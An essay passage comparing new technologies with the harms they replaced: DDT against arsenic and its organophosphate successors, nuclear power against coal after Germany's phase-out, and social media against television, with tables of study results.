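The stability that made DDT attractive also caused its problems, as it did with CFCs. An insecticide that works for weeks after one application saves labour, and Müller's team counted this among DDT's chief merits.

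### What people knew in 1945 and in 1962

Some of the warning signs came before the public could buy DDT. In an early field test in Florida, scientists sprayed one of two neighbouring ponds, and a week later mosquito larvae were dying in both. Waterfowl had carried enough DDT across to kill them. The scientists took this as a sign of DDT's power, but it also showed how easily the chemical could travel. In 1944 the government sprayed an island in New Jersey to get rid of flies, and most of the fish died as well. On one Pacific island, mosquitoes came back in greater numbers after spraying stopped, because DDT had killed their predators.

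The government lifted its restrictions on civilian sales of DDT in August 1945 anyway. Reports of resistant flies and mosquitoes came from Italy the next year. By 1950 the Food and Drug Administration had found that DDT collected in animals' fat and in cows' milk, and thought it "extremely likely that the potential hazard of DDT has been underestimated."

DDT sales kept growing. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) gives a peak of nearly 80 million pounds in 1959. That is similar to the peak for arsenic compounds, but a pound of DDT treated more land. Much of the DDT also went to places where nobody had been using arsenic, such as living rooms, dairy barns and the elm trees along city streets. The comparison with arsenic could not justify these uses, because they did not reduce farmworkers' exposure to it.

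In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson collected scattered research on pesticides and explained it to the public. She did not discover that DDT accumulates, and the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe described thin eggshells only in 1967. In one case she recounted, spraying against budworms in the forests of New Brunswick killed nearly all the young salmon in a river system within days, largely by killing the insects they ate. She also asked who had decided, on everyone else's behalf, that this was acceptable. Contrary to Casida's claim that the book pleaded for a ban on DDT, Carson accepted some use of insecticides. She objected to using them indiscriminately, partly because heavy spraying would breed resistant insects and make the chemicals useless for disease control.

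### The ban and the move to organophosphates

After long EPA hearings on DDT, the hearing examiner recommended keeping its remaining essential uses. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, overruled him in June 1972 and cancelled nearly all of them (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The ban mainly affected cotton. Even before the ban, American use had fallen by 84% from its peak, to about 13 million pounds in 1971. The EPA attributed the decline to resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and earlier restrictions.

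Cotton growers replaced DDT mainly with methyl parathion, a close relative of parathion. Both are organophosphates, which block an enzyme that nerves need in order to stop firing. A heavily poisoned person twitches, drools and may stop breathing. Organophosphates usually break down within days or weeks, so they do not build up in eagles. They are most dangerous to people who mix and spray them, or who enter a field too soon after spraying.

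At the hearings, DDT's makers and the Department of Agriculture defended it by comparing it with its successors rather than its predecessors. They argued that organophosphates were more acutely toxic and more expensive, and they were right about the toxicity. In his order, Ruckelshaus accepted that untrained users of methyl parathion were often careless despite the label instructions, but found that training helped to prevent this. He delayed the ban until the end of the year, partly so that the EPA and the Department of Agriculture could prepare a programme to teach farmers to use the substitutes safely.

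His reasoning depended on how well people can control each chemical. The order described DDT as "an uncontrollable, durable chemical", and no training could remove it from a river once it was released. Protective clothing and a few days' wait can prevent most organophosphate poisonings. That is a good reason to prefer organophosphates if farmworkers actually get both protections.

In its 1975 review, the EPA found no large increase in poisonings due to the DDT ban, but acknowledged that the data were too poor for a detailed answer. It could measure the cost to growers much better. The ban raised the cost of growing cotton by $7.75 million a year, or about 2.2 cents for each American. That figure covers insecticides and their application, but not the cost of worker poisonings.

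In 1974 the EPA set minimum waiting times before workers could re-enter sprayed fields, but stronger action took decades. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Reducing Pesticide Risks* (2020), the EPA later reviewed 47 organophosphates, cancelled 17 and ended almost all use in homes. It also phased out azinphos-methyl because it endangered aquatic life, farmworkers and the people who sprayed it. Accidental poisonings fell by 70% between 1994 and 2004.

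The birds recovered much sooner. Ospreys off Long Island went from raising 4 young a year to 26 as DDE levels fell, and the bald eagle eventually came off the endangered list, with help from laws protecting its nesting sites. Replacing DDT with organophosphates transferred risk from wildlife and people who ate contaminated food to farmworkers.

### Neonicotinoids and total applied toxicity

From the 1990s farmers replaced many organophosphates with two other groups of insecticides. Pyrethroids are synthetic versions of pyrethrum that last longer in sunlight. Neonicotinoids bind to a nerve receptor much more tightly in insects than in mammals. Plants absorb them, so a coating on the seed can protect the seedling, but some of the chemical can also end up in pollen and nectar. In 2012 Casida called the neonicotinoid imidacloprid the most important insecticide.

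Both groups work in tiny doses, so the total weight of insecticide fell, and many people took this as proof that farming was doing less damage. The weight says little, because some pesticides are millions of times more toxic than others. Ralf Schulz, Sascha Bub and colleagues addressed this problem in *Applied pesticide toxicity shifts toward plants and invertebrates*, published in Science in 2021. Bub (2023), in *A systemic large-scale assessment of risks from pesticide use*, reprints the paper and extends the work to Germany. The researchers calculated what they call total applied toxicity:

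total applied toxicity for a group of species = sum over all pesticides of (mass applied ÷ threshold for that group)

The threshold is the level above which regulators consider the risk to that group unacceptable. They take the most sensitive result from standard toxicity tests and apply a safety factor. For imidacloprid, the threshold is 110 milligrams per litre for fish and 1.52 billionths of a gram per insect for pollinators. One kilogram is enough to bring about 9,000 litres of water to the fish threshold, or to give 660 billion bees a threshold dose. For deltamethrin, a pyrethroid, the fish threshold is only 3 billionths of a gram per litre, so a kilogram is enough to bring about 330 billion litres to that level. Because the units differ, readers can use the results to tell whether the pressure on bees is rising, but not whether bees are worse off than fish.

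Schulz and colleagues applied the formula to 381 pesticides used on American farms from 1992 to 2016, with 1,591 thresholds for eight groups of species. The main results for animals were these:

| Group | Change in total applied toxicity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | fell to about a ninth | less use of organophosphates and carbamates, a similar group |
| Fish | roughly level since 2004 | pyrethroids cancelled out the gains |
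| Pollinators | more than doubled between 2005 and 2015 | neonicotinoids |
| Aquatic invertebrates | more than doubled between 2005 and 2015 | pyrethroids |

The weight of insecticide fell by about 40% while the applied toxicity to pollinators and aquatic invertebrates rose. Maize with a bacterial gene for making its own insecticide, which farmers had adopted partly to reduce spraying, received as much applied toxicity per hectare as other maize. Four pyrethroids caused more than 80% of the increase for aquatic invertebrates after 2006. They are hard to monitor because laboratories can detect them in water only at more than a hundred times the level that regulators consider risky.

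Applied toxicity doesn't measure how much poison animals are exposed to. More than 80% of American neonicotinoid use is on seeds, and the formula counts a gram on a buried seed the same as a gram sprayed on a flower. The researchers checked their measure against 1,977 insecticide concentrations from 231 American rivers, lakes and other surface waters. Insecticides exceeded the thresholds more often when applied toxicity was higher, which is good evidence that the measure is useful for aquatic invertebrates. The researchers had no equivalent check for bees, and they present the measure as an indication of possible harm rather than a count of dead animals.

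A less obvious weakness is that the thresholds come from tests of acute toxicity, which would have missed DDT's thinning of eggshells. The ninefold improvement for birds is real for direct poisoning, but it leaves out slow effects and the loss of insects that birds eat.

More recent work suggests that the pattern extends beyond the United States. In Germany, Bub found that applied toxicity fell for land vertebrates but rose threefold for fish, which he traced to pyrethroids. *Increasing applied pesticide toxicity trends counteract the global reduction target* (Wolfram, Bussen and colleagues, 2026) covered 625 pesticides worldwide from 2013 to 2019. *Pesticide Toxicity is Rising*, a summary of that study by Wolfram and Schulz, reports that applied toxicity rose by 6.4% a year for land insects and by more than 30% in total for soil organisms, but fell slightly for land vertebrates and aquatic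 plants. About 20 pesticides were responsible for most of the toxicity to each group, so governments could achieve a lot by restricting a short list.

In 2022, governments agreed to halve the risks from pesticides by 2030, and in 2025 they adopted an indicator based on applied toxicity to track progress, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use, toxicity and ecological harm of pesticides are increasing* (2026). Britain now publishes its own applied toxicity figures for arable crops, which JNCC's *Aggregated Total Applied Toxicity* (2025) breaks down into ten ecological communities. Worldwide figures, which end in 2019, show that only Chile was on course to meet the target.

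### The case for DDT against malaria

There is still a serious case for DDT because it saves people from malaria. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. Its persistence is useful there because one treatment lasts for months. A house also needs far less DDT than a cotton field. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, bans DDT but exempts malaria control. EPA's *DDT*, a web page updated in 2025, lists it among 12 insecticides that the World Health Organization recommends for indoor spraying.

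Some of DDT's defenders go further and blame the American ban for millions of malaria deaths. The ban did not apply to public health uses or to exports. An EPA list of official notices shows that the agency let several states use DDT against plague-carrying fleas and rabid bats in the 1970s, although it refused Louisiana's request to spray cotton in 1975. Mosquitoes' resistance to DDT did more than the ban to weaken malaria control. Farmers contributed to that resistance by exposing mosquitoes to DDT in the fields. In the 1960s the World Health Organization called resistance the most important problem in its insect-control programmes.

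Indoor spraying also exposes the people who live in the houses to DDT, which the EPA classifies as a probable human carcinogen and suspects of affecting human reproduction. For a family in a malarial area, the relevant comparison is with the risk of malaria under the other protection available, such as bed nets or another insecticide. DDT can be the better choice where mosquitoes are still susceptible to it and the alternatives are scarce or no longer work, even though it can be a bad choice for spraying cotton fields.

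### Regrettable substitution and integrated pest management

Chemical regulators use the term *regrettable substitution* for replacing a hazardous substance with another that turns out to be as bad or worse. A standard example is replacing bisphenol A in plastics and till receipts with bisphenol S, a similar compound that also interferes with hormones. The term only partly fits the history of pesticides, because replacing DDT with organophosphates was worse for fruit pickers but much better for ospreys.

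The usual remedy is to check a substitute for persistence, accumulation in the body, toxicity to several species and other hazards before adopting it. That would have helped with DDT, since regulators knew by 1950 that it collected in fat. But comparing one chemical with another leaves out the option of not spraying at all.

Four entomologists at the University of California, led by Vernon Stern, set out the idea of *integrated pest management* in 1959. Farmers who use it regularly count the pests in a field and spray only when the likely damage would cost more than the treatment. They also rotate crops, plant resistant varieties and try to spare the insects and spiders that eat pests. At the DDT hearings, the EPA's lawyers cited pest management, along with other insecticides, as a reason farmers could do without DDT.

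The best-known large trial took place in Indonesia, where heavy spraying had killed the spiders that ate the brown planthopper, a rice pest. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice and began training farmers to inspect their fields. Insecticide use fell sharply and rice harvests held up. The method takes time and skill, and a farmer who waits too long to spray can lose a crop.

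Farmers who plant seed coated with neonicotinoids pay for the insecticide before anyone knows whether the field has a pest. Schulz and colleagues suggest that such preventive treatments, some possibly unnecessary, may help explain the rising toxicity on American maize. Much of the seed comes already coated, so a farmer who would rather wait and count insects may have to order untreated seed specially.

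## Nuclear power and coal, where the old harm was ignored

Supporters of the motor car and of DDT talked about the harms of horses and arsenic and overlooked some of the harms of the new technology. Opponents of nuclear power have often made the reverse mistake, judging reactors by accidents and radioactive waste while leaving out deaths from the smoke of the coal plants that run instead. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011, when coal still supplied more than two-fifths of its electricity, and economists have since tried to estimate the resulting harm.

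### Deaths per terawatt-hour

The world makes far more electricity from coal than from uranium, so total deaths are a poor basis for comparing the two. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives deaths per terawatt-hour instead. One terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
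|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

If a town of 150,000 people ran entirely on coal, about 25 of them would die from it each year, compared with one death about every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power. The differences in death rates between wind, nuclear and solar are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

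The fossil-fuel rates come from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who estimated how many deaths European power stations cause through air pollution and accidents. These are statistical estimates, since death certificates don't record whether a power station contributed to a death. The wind and solar rates come from a database of accidents that Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues compiled from English-language and translated reports. For nuclear power, Our World in Data added 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and divided the sum by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the strain of the evacuation, not from radiation.

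The coal rate is probably too low for the world as a whole. European plants have better pollution controls than most, and later research has found air pollution to be deadlier than scientists believed in 2007. At the 2007 rates, fossil-fuelled electricity would kill 280,000 people a year worldwide, but Our World in Data calculates from newer research that it kills 1.1 to 2.55 million. Coal's global rate could therefore be 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still relies on the 2007 paper because there is no better source.

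The nuclear rate may be too low as well, because the figure of 433 leaves out most of the fatal cancers that small doses of radiation from Chernobyl may cause over people's lifetimes. Forecasts of these deaths vary widely because forecasters disagree about how dangerous very small doses are. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000. With 60,000, nuclear power's rate would be about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, roughly a fifth of the rate for gas and a fortieth of the rate for coal.

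A single disaster can dominate such an average. China's Banqiao dam failed in 1975 and killed about 171,000 people. Without that disaster, the rate for hydropower would be 0.04. A reactor accident that killed as many would raise the nuclear rate to about 1.8, still below gas. None of the rates includes deaths from climate change, which would raise the rates for fossil fuels.

### Germany's phase-out

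A German government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, then reversed that decision a few months later after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Her government shut eight of Germany's 17 reactors in 2011. The last three closed in April 2023.

To measure the effect of closing Germany's reactors, researchers have to estimate how power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) did this with a machine-learning model in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). They then compared a Germany that closed its reactors with one that kept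 them running.

The 2019 working paper gave yearly averages for both cases, which Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, sets out by fuel:

| | With the phase-out (TWh) | Without it (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |
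| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Coal replaced about 65% of the lost nuclear output. Pollution from power stations killed an estimated 8,550 people a year with the phase-out, about 1,140 more than the 7,410 it would have killed without it. Hard coal caused some 900 of those extra deaths. At nuclear power's average death rate, generating the missing 53 terawatt-hours would have caused one or two deaths a year.

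In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from pollution deaths. The working paper's estimate was about $12 billion, so the figure of 1,140 deaths may also be somewhat high, although the cost also depends on the money value placed on a life. The table shows the same amount of renewables in both columns, but a Germany that kept its reactors might have built fewer wind farms. Jarvis and colleagues allowed for this and still found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

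Li and Renuart (2023), in *Environmental Impact of 2011 Germany's Nuclear Shutdown*, estimated the effect on emissions by comparing Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries whose pollution had followed Germany's before 2011. Over five years, nitrogen oxides from energy supply fell by 13% in synthetic Germany and rose by 3% in the real one. The direction agrees with Jarvis and colleagues, but the size of the effect is doubtful because the average used for total nitrogen oxides was 89% Sweden and 11% France, and neither country burns much coal for electricity.

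Estimates of the total death toll vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint that uses hourly generation data, puts it at 5,800. Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, put it at about 24,000 by March 2026. They assumed that the reactors would have kept producing as much as in 2010, and that coal replaced 98% of the lost output up to 2023. They wrongly call their total about six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl, taking 4,000 deaths as the upper limit when several forecasts are much higher. In all the estimates, the phase-out increased deaths.

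Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out, and suggests that people remembered the fear after Chernobyl but could not connect a particular death with a particular coal plant. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) similarly argues that people accept dispersed risks more easily than concentrated ones, which is why plane and train crashes upset the French more than the 3,000 or so deaths on their roads each year.

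### Electricity prices in Japan

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and imported fossil fuels to replace them. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used regional differences in the price increases and found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

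The 2019 working paper *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* estimated at least 1,280 such deaths from 2011 to 2014 in cities with about 28% of the population, and concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had killed more people than the accident. In a research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Together these slightly exceed the estimate for the cities, so the conclusion depended on extending that estimate to the whole country. This would give roughly 4,600 deaths, more than even Our World in Data's higher count of 2,314 for the accident. But people outside the big cities may heat their homes differently, and the abstract of the paper's 2021 version leaves out the comparison with the accident.

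Evacuation was a precaution, and people near the plant had good reason to leave. But moving frail patients out of hospitals and nursing homes killed some who would probably have received only small doses of radiation.

The study also leaves out air pollution from the fuels that replaced nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato of Columbia University estimated that Japan and Germany together could have prevented about 28,000 pollution deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power (State of the Planet, 2019). Deaths from higher electricity prices would be in addition to these.

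### What sceptics of nuclear power reply

Sceptics can accept most of these numbers and still object that an average death rate is a poor guide to rare, very large accidents. Such an accident could leave a city empty for decades even if it killed few people. Jarvis and colleagues reply that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to seem worthwhile.

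Rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose an accident costs €200 billion, close to the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. To justify even €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident every 67 years. Across the eight closed reactors, that is one accident per 530 reactor-years. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Two accidents are a small sample, and one in crowded Germany might cost five times as much. Even at that cost, the closures would be justified only if the accident rate were nearly four times the historical one.

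Radioactive waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so it puts future generations, who have no say, at risk. The death rates don't include that risk. The risk is a better argument against building new reactors than against running existing ones, because Germany has to store decades of waste whether or not it produces a few more years' worth.

A country that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations can use similar equipment to make material for bombs. No death rate can include the resulting risk of nuclear war. That risk is a serious reason to limit the spread of such equipment, but closing reactors in Germany, which has renounced nuclear weapons, does little to reduce it.

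Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that everyone already knew coal probably did more harm than nuclear power. He said the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it gives up fossil fuels. The baseline is then wind and solar, which are about as safe as nuclear power, so comparing deaths doesn't answer that question. Cost, speed of construction and the need for power on still, dark days matter more.

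The answer can therefore change as the mix of power sources on the grid changes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that closing every American reactor would cause 5,200 extra pollution deaths in a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*. Their estimate fell to 260 with the larger supply of renewables they expected by 2030.

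Germany was not close to that point in 2011. Its new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal, but many made up for closed reactors instead. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts the fossil share of German electricity in 2023 at 47%, and estimates that it would have been 27% without the closures. Demsetz's rule is to compare real alternatives, and the real alternative to a German reactor in 2011 was mostly coal.

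### How often warnings prove wrong

If most warnings about technology were false, Germany's experience would be a reason to distrust such warnings in general. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it, often say that it produces many false alarms. Cambridge Network reports that they see it as "a blunt instrument" for beating new technologies to death. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume on early warnings, checked 88 cases that such critics had put forward. The chapter builds on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

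They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national ones, and then for journal articles.

About a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged spruce forests in the eastern United States. Scientists were still unsure about another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. Some alarms had never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Others involved a trade-off, such as nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism but can form substances that cause cancer.

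Only four cases passed. In 1976, American officials tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 they encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return. They also required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin and were slow to allow food irradiation.

The low count of four out of 88 does not show how often warnings are wrong, because the 88 were cases that critics had picked out, not a sample of all warnings. The standard for proving a warning false was also high, since the International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that time listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. The many unsettled cases could still turn out either way. Two of the four, swine flu and maize blight, are natural hazards, so saccharin and food irradiation are the only confirmed false alarms about a technology.

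A larger problem is that the test covers only whether a risk was real, and a government can do harm by acting against a real risk. Hansen and Tickner refused to call nuclear power a false alarm, because reactors can have accidents, produce waste and cost a great deal. They make a good case that fear was not the main reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants, as borrowing became expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

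But they were answering John Graham, co-author of *Risk vs. Risk*, who had argued that stopping nuclear construction left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. They replied with the drawbacks of nuclear power and did not estimate how many people fossil fuels killed. By their definition, Germany's phase-out could never count as a false alarm, however many people died from coal smoke, because a reactor accident is a real possibility.

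Hansen and Tickner accept that the net harm from a mistaken regulation depends on the alternatives. They call fear of false alarms "misplaced" because false alarms are much rarer than real dangers that governments failed to act on, and because well-designed precautions can encourage innovation. They add that the false alarms they found mostly cost money, though the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths. Regulators' delay of food irradiation probably harmed people's health too, because irradiation kills germs that cause food poisoning.

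## Social media in place of television and gatekeepers

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and similar services show people posts, pictures and videos from other users, in an order that software chooses. About 5.24 billion people used social media in late 2025, typically for more than two hours a day (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). Early defenders argued that time online was better than time watching television, and that posting was better than depending on editors and broadcasters to be heard. Both comparisons were partly true, but they left out most of the harms for which parents, and more recently a jury, have blamed the platforms.

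### Shirky on television

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, made the comparison with television in a talk, *Gin, Television, and Cognitive Surplus* (2008). He recalled a historian's claim that Londoners got through the shock of the industrial revolution by drinking gin. After the Second World War, people in rich countries suddenly had a great deal of free time, and Shirky thought the television sitcom had done for them what gin did for Londoners.

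Americans watched about 200 billion hours of television a year. Shirky and Martin Wattenberg of IBM estimated that all of Wikipedia had taken about 98 million hours of thought, or roughly one two-thousandth of that time. If people with internet access worldwide spent 1% of their viewing time making and sharing things, they would have enough time for about 100 Wikipedias a year. Shirky did not expect everything they made to be worthwhile. He defended even grown men who pretended to be elves in online games, arguing that "It's better to do something than to do nothing." His 2010 book *Cognitive Surplus* developed the argument with more serious examples, such as Ushahidi, a website on which Kenyans mapped the violence after their 2007 election.

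The harm Shirky described, the loss of free time to passive watching, has hardly fallen. The American Time Use Survey recorded about 2.8 hours of television a day in 2008 and 2.6 in 2024. Social media has taken far more time than the 1% he imagined, and people spend most of that time watching. In November 2025 James Boasberg, a federal judge, rejected an American government monopoly case against Meta and found that friends' posts took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos, increasingly from strangers.

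Volunteers still write Wikipedia, and Shirky was right that many people would make things if they could. He also warned that the results could be "a marvel, or a catastrophe", depending on what people did with the opportunity. But watching short videos on a phone for an hour is much like watching television, which Shirky wanted people to do less of.

### Zuckerberg on gatekeepers

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the comparison with gatekeepers in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, published in Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019). He recalled feeling as a student that the Iraq war might have gone differently if more people had been able to share their experiences. He said people no longer had to rely on gatekeepers in politics and the media, and called their new power a "Fifth Estate". His examples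 were #BlackLivesMatter, #MeToo and a church group that organised food during a hurricane.

This harm has fallen much more than the one Shirky described. Someone with a phone and no connections in broadcasting can now reach millions. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025 found that 54% of Americans had got news from social media or video sites in the previous week, compared with 50% from television. But a few companies now decide which posts most people see. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Facebook made too many decisions about speech on its own, and proposed an independent board to hear appeals. He still thought the platforms had spread power more than concentrated it.

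He was also more candid than most people who argue from a predecessor's harms, because he listed ways the internet was different: more people could speak, ideas spread faster, like-minded people could form groups that might become more extreme, and anyone could broadcast violence or self-harm live. He even made the point about growth in use, saying that if a tiny share of billions of users cause harm, "that can still be a lot of harm."

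His remedies were to remove dangerous posts and fake accounts, and Facebook had more than 35,000 people working on security. That approach can reduce incitement and fraud, but it does nothing about a classmate's party photographs, which break no rules yet can make someone who was not invited miserable.

### Harms with no counterpart in the comparison

Platforms earn their money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. For each post a person might see, the software estimates how likely that person is to click, comment, share or keep watching. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed. From 2017 Facebook gave an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, according to internal documents that the *Washington Post* reported in 2021. So a post that enraged people could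 outrank one they were glad to have seen. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

Television networks competed for audiences too, but they could not build a different schedule for each viewer. It is less clear how much damage personalized ranking does. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

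People compared themselves with others before the internet, and television showed them lives more glamorous than their own, but the people on a social media feed are often classmates and colleagues, who post their best moments and whose likes and followers everyone can count. In internal Instagram research that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The figure is based on what the girls believed about the app, so it cannot show how they would have felt without it.

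Social media lets strangers message children directly, which television did not. In 2023, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, told a US Senate subcommittee that about one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in a company survey had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

People can also feel pressure to join social media because everyone else has. Students who are not on the app where their friends arrange parties may miss the parties, and they miss more as more friends join. Conversations about last night's television also put some pressure on people to watch, but people without a television could still receive invitations.

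### What happens when people leave or join

Researchers usually report changes in mood in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the range past about 4% of other people.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The main comparison covered 1,661 people willing to do this for less than $102, whom the researchers randomly assigned to deactivate or keep their accounts. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. They spent less time online overall and more time socialising with friends and family and watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised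 political views and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

The extra television viewing complicates Shirky's argument. Facebook had displaced television, as he hoped, but it had also displaced time with other people, and the participants felt slightly better when they went back to both.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

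People who left Facebook for the longer period improved by 0.060 standard deviations, and people who left Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result is not once the researchers adjust for the many other outcomes they tested. The average improvement across both platforms is roughly equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The largest effect for Instagram, 0.111, was among women aged 18 to 24, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

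They also tracked some participants' phones, with permission. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. The Instagram experiment therefore compared having Instagram with having a phone that still had TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat on it. If those apps affect mood in much the same way as Instagram, the experiment would find little difference even if all of them together did considerable harm.

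Meta employees worked on the study, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text. A bigger limitation is that fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and those who agree to give up an app for $25 a week may differ from those who refuse.

Researchers have to go back to Facebook's first years for a baseline closer to life without social media. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before it opened to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges that did not have it yet. This isolates the effect of Facebook if the two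 groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or were not in a fraternity or sorority, and who might therefore feel that others were having a better time. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. These findings suggest that social comparison caused the harm.

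Facebook had no news feed for most of this period, so engagement ranking cannot explain the result, nor can the result show how much harm today's feeds do. Braghieri and colleagues also note that they did not measure Facebook's benefits, such as easier contact with distant friends and family, so they cannot say whether it made people worse off overall.

### Users who would prefer that nobody had the product

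Defenders of social media often reply that billions of people choose to use it. Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*, the inference that if people freely choose something, it must be better for them than going without. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this inference for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

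They asked each student how much money it would take to give up the app for four weeks, and told them that a computer would later draw an offer at random for some of them. Students would get the offer only if it was at least as high as the amount they had named, so they had good reason to answer honestly. The researchers then repeated the question for a case in which the other participants at the same college had also been asked to stop in return for payment. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to receive, for all participants at their college to stop, including themselves. These were the average answers from people who used the apps:

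| Over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user stops while others carry on | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The user stops, and others have been asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part stops | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to stop using the app. Among non-users, 83% would pay to be rid of TikTok and 56% to be rid of Instagram.

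The answers are consistent because they use different baselines. Let u(1, X) be the well-being, in dollars, of someone who uses the app when a share X of other people do, and u(0, X) the well-being of someone who does not. Then:

value of using the app = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

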